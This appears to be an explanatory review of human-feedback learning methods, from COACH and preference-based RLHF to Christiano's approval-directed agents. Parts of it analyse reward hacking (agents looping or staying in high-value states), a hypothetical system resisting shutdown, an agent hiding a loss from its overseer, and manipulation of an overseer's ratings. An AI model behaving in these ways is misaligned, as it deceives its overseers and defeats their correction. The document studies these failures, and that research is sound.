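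The paper's proofs explain why the same update can work for different kinds of feedback. If f is a reward, the unfaded trace credits each action with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, which is the return. If f is an advantage, the later values average out to zero, because an advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average, so only the action's own advantage remains. The paper calls f policy feedback if it is 1 for the action the trainer wants and 0 for any other. In that case, the learner gets the highest total by choosing the action the trainer wants every time.

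The researchers then tested E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER with each type of feedback in a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes per combination. The table shows their results alongside those from 2017.

| Feedback | Study | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH (2017) or E-COACH (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2017 | Succeeds | Can fail | Poor at λ = 0, reasonable at λ = 0.9 |
| Reward | 2021 | Succeeds | Falters | Succeeds |
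| Correctness of the action | 2017 | Fails | Succeeds, slightly ahead | Succeeds |
| Correctness of the action | 2021 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Advantage | 2017 | Slow, 14% still failing after 100 episodes | Bad at first, 29% never improve | Best |
| Advantage | 2021 | Succeeds | Has difficulty | Succeeds |

TAMER learns poorly from plain reward because it cannot pass credit for the +5 back to the earlier moves that led to it. Most moves in the 2017 grid earn 0 whichever way they lead, so TAMER has the same problem as a one-step learner that could not choose between the paths in the corridor.

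The two studies disagree about whether Q-learning works when the feedback marks each action as correct or incorrect. It failed in the 2017 study because of another loop that earned positive total feedback. At γ = 0.99, moving back and forth earns alternating 1s and 0s, for a discounted total of about 50, while the nine-step route to the goal earns at most about 13. Shah and colleagues argue that adding up the 1s leads to the right policy, but they assume that correct actions keep earning 1 forever, so their argument doesn't cover tasks in which the feedback stops at the goal. E-COACH also adds up feedback, so its guarantee for this type of feedback depends on the same assumption.

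### Deep COACH and its feedback budget

The original COACH relied on hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network and tested the result, Deep COACH, in the video game Minecraft. The network first learned to compress 10,000 images from random play, without human feedback. The trainer's comments then adjusted only its small final layers, so the program needed few comments. It also stored short stretches of play that ended in a comment and learned from each one repeatedly.

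Two of the paper's authors trained the agent. With fewer than 100 comments, they took 10 to 15 minutes to teach it to walk to a gold block or to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. The patrol is awkward to express as reward. If an agent got points at each corner and lost points for crossing the middle, it would learn to stay in one corner and collect points there.

Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block within a few episodes, while the original COACH did not learn this reliably. On the patrol task, Deep COACH kept moving around the room, whereas Deep TAMER stopped frequently and in some trials permanently lost what it had learned. The Deep COACH trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and had almost stopped by the end of the task. This agrees with the interpretation of feedback as advantage, but the trainers knew the theory, so it is weak evidence about how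 other people behave. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users to future work.

Deep COACH also doesn't meet the conditions of the original proof. Its feedback is only −1, 0 or +1, so it gives the direction of an improvement but not its size. The algorithm also reuses stored feedback, which can become outdated. If a trainer praised the detour when the agent was still walking through green squares, that praise no longer applies once the agent has learned the shortest route. The algorithm corrects for changes in the probability of the stored actions, but it doesn't change the feedback.

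Errors in feedback also do more harm when feedback is limited. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) added random errors to the feedback that Deep COACH received. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the agent still learned from unlimited noisy feedback, though less well than from clean feedback. When the noisy feedback was limited, the agent's performance deteriorated and it eventually unlearned what it knew.

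### People differ

Later research has not settled on one way to interpret everyone's feedback. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) still lists value, advantage and label as alternatives. Treating feedback as reward has the least support, but it has worked in some projects. Zhang and colleagues describe one that trained a prosthetic arm controller this way, using feedback from a person. The controller learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not.

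Zhang and colleagues also report that trainers have different styles. Some reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mostly punish, and some hardly respond at all. A trainer's style can depend on their experience training pets and on how the agent responds. The meaning of silence also varies. In one experiment, researchers told some trainers that the agent would treat silence as positive feedback and told others that it would treat silence as negative. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the way its trainer had been told it would. *GUIDE* (2024), a paper on training agents with real-time feedback, describes a large gap in understanding how such individual differences affect training.

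The original COACH paper's claim that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour is thus better supported than its choice of the advantage as the exact form of that feedback. A designer who does not know which feedback style a trainer will use could choose a learner that tolerates several, as E-COACH tries to do, or one that infers the style during training.

### When praise makes the agent stop

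A wrong assumption about feedback can reverse its effect. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach the TurtleBot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and praised it with many rapid button presses. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it with a single press, it drove forward.

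TAMER had added up the rapid presses, so it predicted a large number for staying. Suppose it predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A single +1 for staying is 4 less than predicted, so TAMER lowers that prediction, and if it falls below 3, the robot drives off. The trainer had judged the action correctly and the robot had not exploited a loophole, but TAMER treated a small number meant to confirm a habit as a lower score. With COACH, any positive number makes staying more likely.

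## Preferences between clips: judgements of decisions read as reward

Choosing the better of two actions is easier for a trainer than using a button to rate each one. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward model to many such choices. The reward model predicts human feedback, so the agent can practise against its scores when nobody is watching. This method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017, and developers later used it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

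### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each step of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for two clips are S₁ and S₂, the logistic formula turns the difference between them into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip 73 per cent, and a lead of 4 gives it 98 per cent. The program adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It measures progress by a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model gave 73 per cent to the clip that the person chose, the loss is 0.31, and if it gave 73 per cent to the other clip, the loss is 1.31. A model that always gives 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69.

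The formula works whatever a step's score stands for. Most developers have assumed that it is a reward, so that people compare the reward collected in each clip, which researchers call the partial return:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. Bradley Knox, the lead author, is one of TAMER's inventors. The paper calls this departure regret:

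regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −Σ A\*(s, a)

The sum runs over the steps of the clip, and the stars mean that the values assume optimal play. A perfect clip has a regret of 0, and every other clip has a positive regret. To predict choices, the program uses the negative of the regret as the clip's total in the logistic formula. COACH's advantage, by contrast, compares an action with what the learner usually does.

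If chance plays no part in the task, regret takes a form that is easier to calculate:

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two agents start four steps from a goal, so the best return from the start is −4. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return account predicts an even split. The first agent ends where the best return is −2, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends where the best return is −6, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret account predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the first clip.

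The accounts can also favour opposite clips. In another of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but stops before the crash, while a second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

The two accounts can also differ when chance is involved. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, and regret doesn't depend on the luck. The accounts always agree only when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

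### Which account fits people

Knox and colleagues collected choices from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The workers were taught that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. A coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. The workers practiced driving the van, then each saw 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

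| Account of the choices | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts the choices better, improving on a coin toss by about 1.7 times as much as the other account does. Both accounts still leave most of the variation unexplained. Part of this is unavoidable, because people could also answer "same", and any such answer has a loss of at least 0.69.

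A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), though the van's start and end positions should not have affected these choices if people judged only the reward within the clip. This is good evidence against pure partial return but weaker evidence for regret in particular, since an account that mixed the two in other proportions might fit better. The task also had no randomness, so the study could not show whether people forgive a good decision that has an unlucky result.

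The researchers then fitted reward models to the human choices under each account and trained agents on those models. With roughly 180 or more choices, both accounts always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret account did so more often.

However, the partial-return account needed extra data to do this well. Adding the same constant to the score of every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But it can change the best behaviour, because a bonus for every step rewards delay, as the praise of TAMER's trainers did. Knox and colleagues therefore collected a second batch of choices solely to improve the partial-return results. It included clips in which the van reached the end of the task early. Without this batch, agents trained under the partial-return account did worse than agents that moved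 at random.

Choices based on outcomes can also hide whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, for an average gain of 0.5. Someone who consistently picks the better outcome prefers the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing one. They would make the same choices if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then lose 0.5 on average. Someone who judges decisions would prefer both gambling clips to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and the safe clip to both gambling clips when it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policies, whereas choices based on partial return sometimes do not.

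### An advantage used as a reward

If people judge decisions but the program treats their choices as comparisons of total reward, it fits its scores to the wrong quantity. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the fitting procedure is the same under both accounts. The scores that best fit the choices therefore estimate the optimal advantage, and a standard algorithm then maximises their sum as if they were rewards.

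With exact advantages this does no harm. Since no optimal advantage is above 0, no sequence of actions can have a total above 0, and an agent gets 0 only by choosing a best action at every step. The policy that maximises the sum is therefore also optimal under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. This is why the direct route still had the highest total in the corridor, where a step forward had an advantage of 0 and a step back −2.

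Advantages can even speed up learning, because the agent can tell from its first step whether it has chosen well. On 100 randomly generated grids, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

The estimates can all be off by the same amount, though, because comparisons between clips of equal length do not fix the zero point. Suppose the program's estimates in the corridor are all 1.5 too high. A step forward now scores 1.5 and a step back −0.5, which predicts the same choices as before. But a step back followed by a step forward totals 1, so an agent that adds up the scores without discounting will step back and forth forever. The feedback of TAMER's trainers contained positive circuits like this one, but here the circuit can arise even if people answered every question correctly.

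Estimates that are too low make agents stop too soon. If a robot should patrol a building indefinitely and every estimate is 0.5 too low, each lap lowers its total. The robot then gets a higher total by ending the episode, even with an action that it scores at −10.

Knox and colleagues tested this reasoning in 1,080 runs on very small grids. In each run they compared an agent that added up the estimated advantages with one that took the action with the highest estimate. They used the sign of the loop with the highest total score to predict which agent would do better, since a positive loop makes an agent avoid ending the episode and a negative one makes it try to end it. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of these. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible. Mistaking advantage for reward was usually harmless on these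 grids, but designers can't rely on that because nobody has yet explained what determines the sign of the best loop.

One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended and count each extra step as 0, so that a constant added to the other steps no longer cancels out. In the experiments, this moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The researchers also subtracted the highest estimate in each state directly, which removed the difference between the two agents in 90 small grids. They advise against this in practice because it could change the best policy if people had judged by partial return.

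It is simpler to take the action with the highest estimated advantage. An error that is the same for every action does not change which one ranks highest. The agent does not add up estimates over time, so it cannot inflate a total by repeating a loop, and it needs no further training to work out long-term plans. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0, and TAMER chooses actions the same way using its predicted feedback.

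### One answer per episode

Chatbot developers already set γ to 0 in effect. Usually, a rater sees a prompt and two possible answers and picks one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, as if the conversation ended after each answer. The chatbot writes an answer in many small pieces, but the whole answer counts as one action because the user responds only when it is complete.

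Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because conversations usually continue, and a clarifying question may get little reward now but lead to a much better answer later. The developer also can't use the choices to pick a discount factor, because each clip is one step long and the fitted scores are the same at every γ. If the scores are advantages, the difficulty disappears, because the best answer is the one with the highest score. The code is the same under both interpretations.

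This interpretation would neatly explain why the procedure works, but the evidence that people judge by regret comes from a task in which a van moves around a grid. People rating a chatbot's answers may not think about the rest of the conversation, and they can be misled about an answer's consequences. The interpretation would start to matter in practice if a developer used the same scores to train a chatbot over whole conversations. The chatbot would then be rewarded for the sum of its estimated advantages, and errors in those estimates could encourage it to prolong conversations or cut them short.

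### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a less reassuring analysis of the same fitting procedure. It shows that a reward model that scores states instead of actions can give a high reward to a state that is only useful for reaching another. The paper introduces the problem with the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. That person may like vegetables or may only want to be healthy, and an assistant that cannot tell which may cook them more vegetables when they would much rather have a healthier ice cream.

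Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where the reward is M. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

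With ε = 0.1 and M = 20, a full cycle lasts 12 steps on average, ten in the common state and one in each of the others, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The best average is therefore 19/12, or about 1.58 per step.

The difference in value between two states is how much more reward an agent collects in the long run if it starts in one instead of the other. An agent at the goal collects 20 and reaches the common state one step later. A step is worth 1.58 on average, so the goal's lead over the common state is 18.42. An agent in the intermediate state first receives a reward of −1 and uses another step worth 1.58, so the intermediate state's lead is 15.83.

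| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 15.83 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.42 |

Suppose a reward model treats the last column as rewards. Completing the cycle averages (15.83 + 18.42)/12, or about 2.85 per step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 15.83 per step. An agent that maximises the average score will therefore stay there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

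Theorem 3 in the paper shows that ordinary reward learning can produce this mistake even with unlimited data. It assumes that people judge a clip by the reward within it plus the value of the state in which it ends. It also assumes that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and that the comparisons link all the states. The reward within the two clips is then the same and cancels out, so the choices depend only on the values of the end states. A program that believes it is fitting rewards recovers the values, up to a constant. The agent will stay in the intermediate state whenever

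M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²).

For ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.11/0.99, or about 1.12. At M = 1.2, staying scores 0.167 per step and the full cycle scores 0.113, so the agent stays. At M = 1.1, staying scores 0.083 and the cycle scores 0.098, so the agent completes the cycle as intended. The trip to the goal is worthwhile only if M is above 1, and the agent goes wrong for almost all such values.

The scores don't have to be pure values. Marklund and colleagues also consider a mixture, with a share β of value and a share 1 − β of true reward. The smallest share that makes the agent stop at the intermediate state depends on how rare and how large the final reward is:

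| ε | M | Share of value needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1.5% |

The required share is roughly ε + 1/M when ε is small and M is large. The agent can collect a small fraction of the goal's value at every step by staying, but it can collect the goal's reward only about once every 1/ε steps. Staying can therefore earn more in total. Theorem 1 in the paper states that, in this environment, for any fixed minimum share of value, however small, the agent fails if the goal is valuable and rare enough.

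According to Marklund and colleagues, two features make an environment vulnerable. The agent can only rarely visit states with high reward, and it can easily stay in or return to states with high value but poor reward. *Montezuma's Revenge* has both features. The character must cross a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

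The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on people's choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute and then gradually lengthens the time. If the reward model gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist earns the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. In another hypothetical case, people want a system to shut down, and the reward model gives it credit for steps towards shutting down. The system then has an incentive to stay on and repeat those steps.

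### Why the verdicts differ

Knox and colleagues find that misread preferences usually do little damage, while Marklund and colleagues find that they can produce the worst possible behaviour. These findings can differ even if people behave the same way in both analyses. In the three-state example, both accounts predict that someone comparing moving to the goal with staying in the intermediate state will prefer moving by a margin of 2.58, and so choose it 93 per cent of the time.

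The difference comes mainly from whether the reward model assigns that margin to actions or to states. If it scores actions, it can give moving 0 and staying −2.58, which penalises the agent for every extra step in the intermediate state. If it can score only states, it has to rate the goal 2.58 above the intermediate state. From comparisons elsewhere it learns that the intermediate state is 15.83 above the common one. The agent then receives this high score at every step it stays there, because a value, unlike an advantage, does not subtract the value of already being in the state.

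The mild result also depends on accuracy. Comparing actions in the same state does not show whether both scores are too high. If the program added 3 to both scores in the intermediate state, moving would score 3 and staying 0.42. Predicted choices would not change, but the full cycle would average 3/12 = 0.25 per step, less than the 0.42 for staying, so an agent that added up the scores would stay. So a reward model that scores actions is safe only if the best action in each state scores close to 0.

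Both failures occur only if the learner adds up scores over time. Given the same scores, an agent that looked only one step ahead and chose the action leading to the state with the higher value would correctly move from the common state to the intermediate one, and from there to the goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove the severe result only for their three-state environment, and they expect their exact definition of mixed reward and value to be too strict for real cases. Knox and colleagues tested small grids, many of which gave the agent a clear place to stop. Neither analysis shows how often the problem occurs in large systems.

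### Teaching people to give the assumed kind of feedback

A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the algorithm to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery van. They kept the task's true reward the same and tried to make people's choices follow either partial return or regret.

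In one experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it but were not told to use it. This was a proof of concept, since a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function. In another experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. In a follow-up, people learned the method with the van, then made choices about a spaceship in a new task with different rewards. The simplest intervention changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

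| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it, same task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it, new task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No meaningful difference |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

The p-values don't measure the size of the shifts, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effects of changing the question as relatively small. Each group in the teaching experiments made about 500 choices, but with only ten people per group, the evidence is weaker than the number of choices suggests. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

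Regret training may have failed to carry over to the spaceship because it was tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than people who had learned partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return. This result supports the 2022 finding that people naturally judge decisions.

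Reward models were usually better, but not always, when people's choices agreed more closely with the assumed account. In the original van task, people trained to judge by partial return did so more consistently, yet the reward models fitted to their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to partial return leaving out information the algorithm needs, such as the zero point.

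The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the van task with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the reward in the clip and where the van ended up, including by luck. The answers did not move significantly towards that standard but did move significantly towards regret (p < 0.05). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. For example, a system can learn from judgements of outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions that it should not buy a ticket.

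## Approval-directed agents: Christiano's proposal

In the methods described so far, people rated behaviour that an agent had already carried out. Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* (2014) instead proposed an agent that would predict its overseer's opinion of each action before acting. The essay predates his 2017 work on comparing clips and is now on the website Arbital with several follow-ups. Christiano was concerned about the safety of future AI systems that might become more capable than people. The essays rely on arguments and thought experiments, and he did not build such an agent for them.

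### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

In the easiest version to imagine, Arthur has a program that can answer questions in ordinary language. For every action, Arthur asks the program how Hugh would rate it from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The real Hugh usually doesn't have to answer, so he can oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can have assistants and powerful computers, and he can think hard about decisions too small for a real person to bother with. In chess, for example, he could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine, as well as its final move.

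Christiano suggests a few hours of reflection because the effects are much easier to predict than those of very long reflection, which might change Hugh's priorities. Someone who thought about a question for a thousand years might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation.

Hugh's judgement still limits what Arthur can do. If Arthur finds a brilliant queen sacrifice that Hugh would consider a blunder even after long thought, it will play another move. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with two similar designs, one that does what the user would tell it to do and one that does what the user would prefer it to do. He calls all three act-based agents and says they share the drawback of having only as much foresight as the user.

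### Hiding a loss

Suppose Arthur manages Hugh's shop, and a new range of products loses money in its first month. Arthur expects the range to be profitable by the end of the year, but it also expects Hugh to cancel the range if he sees the loss. Arthur can report the loss or hide it.

An agent with the goal of maximising the year's profit would hide the loss if it expected £50,000 after an honest report and £80,000 after a dishonest one. An approval-directed agent could make the same forecasts and still report the loss. Hugh would like the extra £30,000, but he would probably give a low rating to hiding losses from him.

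The two agents also behave differently when Hugh wants to switch them off. The first has a reason to resist, because it can't make a profit once it has stopped. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent that has strong instructions to turn off but believes it could serve its users better by continuing to run. The agent shuts down if it predicts that they would approve of it doing so. He also discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, in which an agent considers taking apart the user's brain to learn everything the user wants. This might help an agent trying to satisfy the user's wishes, but even a weak predictor could tell that the user wouldn't approve.

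A designer could instead add honesty and obedience to the first agent's goal, but would then have to define them in advance for every situation. An approval-directed agent relies on Hugh's judgement of each case as it comes up. This includes abstract questions, such as how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, where a designer might otherwise build a permanent mistake into the agent. However, Arthur's honesty depends on Hugh's, so if Hugh would approve of hiding the loss from his bank, Arthur would hide it.

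### Predicted and received approval

Seeking approval doesn't always rule out deceit. Suppose Arthur could permanently distort Hugh's judgement by sending him a message. The table gives invented ratings for this message and for an honest report.

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is now | Rating from Hugh after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Manipulative message | 0.1 | 1.0 |

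If Arthur maximises the approval it will actually receive, it compares 0.8 for the report with 1.0 for the message and sends the message, because the message also changes Hugh, who does the rating. If Arthur instead predicts how Hugh would rate each action as he is now, it compares 0.8 with 0.1 and sends the report. Later changes to Hugh can't raise either of these predicted ratings, so Arthur gains nothing by changing him.

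Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares approval direction with an earlier remedy for wireheading, where an agent tampers with its own reward signal. In that remedy, the agent evaluates plans with its current reward program, which would give a low score to most plans for editing it. Demski calls preventing this tampering the easy problem. In the hard problem, the score depends on what a human thinks, and the agent can manipulate the human. Approval direction evaluates actions with the human's current judgement, much as the earlier remedy used the current program.

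The solution is less clean when Arthur has to learn approval from examples. In this version, Hugh enters ratings for some actions after the fact, including actions that Arthur did not take, and Arthur predicts what the entry for each possible action would be. It may be unsure whether the person entering the ratings will be Hugh as he is now or a manipulated Hugh. Let p be the probability that he has been manipulated. Arthur applies the same p to both actions, so their expected ratings are:

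honest report: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.8 − 0.5p

manipulative message: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

The message scores higher if p is above 0.5, so expecting to manipulate Hugh can lead Arthur to do it. Christiano notes a similar danger if an outsider might later gain access to the ratings. The outsider's entries could influence Arthur as soon as it expects them, and this influence might even be how the outsider gains access. Christiano considers learning from examples promising but would not use it where the stakes were high. Uesato and colleagues later tested a related method, decoupled approval, in experiments on tampering.

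In real training, a proposal can still mislead the person who reads it, and Christiano says some safety researchers consider this fatal to the approach. Issa Rice points out in the notes *Possibility of act-based agents* that how well one-step choice protects against longer deceptions also depends on what counts as one action. The protection is strong if an action is a single email, but much weaker if it is a plan for running the shop all year.

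### What Hugh has to know

An overseer needs to know much less to judge an action than to choose between whole futures, which might require knowing what life should be like in a thousand years. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose that, given the evidence, there is a 70 per cent chance that the diamond is in box A. With only this evidence and enough time to weigh it, the overseer would rate A higher without knowing where the diamond is, and that is enough to make the agent choose well.

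Problems arise when the overseer knows more than the agent. Suppose Arthur is driving towards a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01. Arthur therefore crosses, although a small delay would be better than a 1 per cent risk of disaster.

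Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect how much is at stake. If he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to waiting, waiting has the higher expected rating. As before, crossing is rated highest if the bridge is sound, and waiting is rated highest if it isn't. So a correct ranking is enough only when the agent can predict it. Otherwise, the size of the ratings matters too. Hugh can also rate the decision by what Arthur knew, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur had good reason to think the bridge was safe. Christiano recommends doing both.

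### Why mistakes might stay small

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently than agents with the wrong goal. If Hugh is tired and hardly reads the proposals, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might hide the error in its goal, since Hugh would correct it if he found out. An approval-directed agent would have a reason to hide its mistakes only if Hugh's ratings favoured concealment.

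In his essay on act-based agents, Christiano argues that agents with many different initial flaws can end up behaving correctly. An agent that understands its user only roughly may still predict that the user would rather it asked questions than deceived or killed anyone. If it asks, the user can correct its other mistakes.

Yudkowsky objects that a program that studies people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some measure of benefit, and get the measure slightly wrong. It could then predict that they would approve of a disastrous action that scores well on this measure. Christiano replies that it would be comically bad to predict that a person would approve of their own death, and that a capable learner should at least notice that it was uncertain. They disagree partly about whether the mistake looks obvious only because people are good at predicting other people.

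In a comment on the same essay, Ryan Carey points out a danger in searching for the highest-rated action. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives a near-perfect score to one action in a million. An agent that samples ten ordinary human actions will almost certainly not encounter such an error, but an agent that searches ten million possibilities will find about ten on average. It will probably choose one of them, because it always takes the action with the highest score. Christiano's crater example illustrates typical errors well, but not the highly atypical ones that a search for the maximum favours.

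### Goals inside the predictor

Another objection is that Arthur may pursue goals internally even if it chooses its outward actions by approval. To predict Hugh's ratings accurately, it may have to plan its own calculations, and planning is goal-directed. Christiano replies that approval could guide these internal decisions too, so that Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Arthur would then have less reason to look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

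Arthur can't consult Hugh's approval before every internal step, because working out what Hugh would approve of itself requires steps such as moving data between registers. At that level, Arthur just follows instructions that a programmer or a training process chose. The same is true of a goal-directed agent, so Christiano doesn't see this as a special defect of approval direction. But he thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts.

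Rice's notes give two reasons for doubt. An agent that maximises approval is still maximising something, so it may just be a goal-directed agent with an unusual goal. Training might also produce a predictor containing its own goal-pursuing process, which predicts well for a while and later takes over. One proposed defence is to train and test the agent on its worst behaviour as well as its average behaviour. In 2014, Christiano thought that a search that tested whole agents from the outside, without controlling their inner workings, probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent. He later withdrew this conclusion and came to think that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, probably could.

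Other researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than good decisions. A goal such as winning at chess can be stated briefly even when the behaviour it calls for is complicated. There is also far more evidence about what causes what than about which actions a particular person approves of. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano imagines a person who has to win the approval of alien overseers. That person could watch the aliens, work out what they seem to want, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent could also infer goals from behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. It would then need only a few ratings to confirm that overseers approve of actions that lead to the outcomes they want.

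Christiano sees an advantage in treating the inferred goal as a tool. If Arthur concludes that Hugh wants profit, but predicts that Hugh would object to selling faulty heaters, it can set the profit goal aside. This works only if Arthur's prediction doesn't depend on the mistaken goal. If it does, Yudkowsky's objection applies again.

### Helping the overseer keep up

Arthur will not make a good decision if Hugh can't recognise it as good. To address this, Christiano proposes letting Hugh use earlier versions of Arthur as assistants. Training begins with an Arthur much less capable than Hugh. When Arthur proposes an action, the real Hugh evaluates it with some probability, and a program learns to predict his ratings.

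Once this first Arthur is useful, Hugh can consult copies of it before he rates a proposal. If the proposal is to buy a rival shop, he might ask one copy to check the rival's accounts and another to look for reasons against buying. These better-informed ratings train a second Arthur, which learns to make judgements in seconds that took Hugh and his assistants days. Copies of the second Arthur then help Hugh oversee a third, and the process can continue as long as Hugh and his assistants can evaluate the next agent's actions. Christiano later developed this into iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which assistants improve the overseer's judgement (amplification) and a faster agent learns to reproduce it (distillation).

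Even a well-staffed overseer can miss facts that the agent knows. Suppose Arthur recommends a cheap supplier and doesn't mention that the firm is about to go bankrupt. Hugh would rate the recommendation highly because he sees only the price. Arbital's *Informed oversight* discusses the problem of giving the overseer access to what the agent knows. The overseer can sometimes reward the agent for justifying its answer, as with a completed sudoku, which anyone can check. It is harder to show that a picture contains no secret message, because the agent could prove there is a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that there isn't one. The overseer could examine the agent's internal workings instead, but would have to understand how the agent thinks.

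Yudkowsky also questioned whether combining assistants can produce something much more capable than any one of them. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he saw a bottleneck in building a system from copies that each run for at most a day in total. People often need years to master a subject, and it is unclear how a series of copies that each work for a day could replace that. He also doubted that the result would be safe. Christiano replied that he doesn't assume safe parts always make a safe whole. He wants to start with weak agents that are not doing harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

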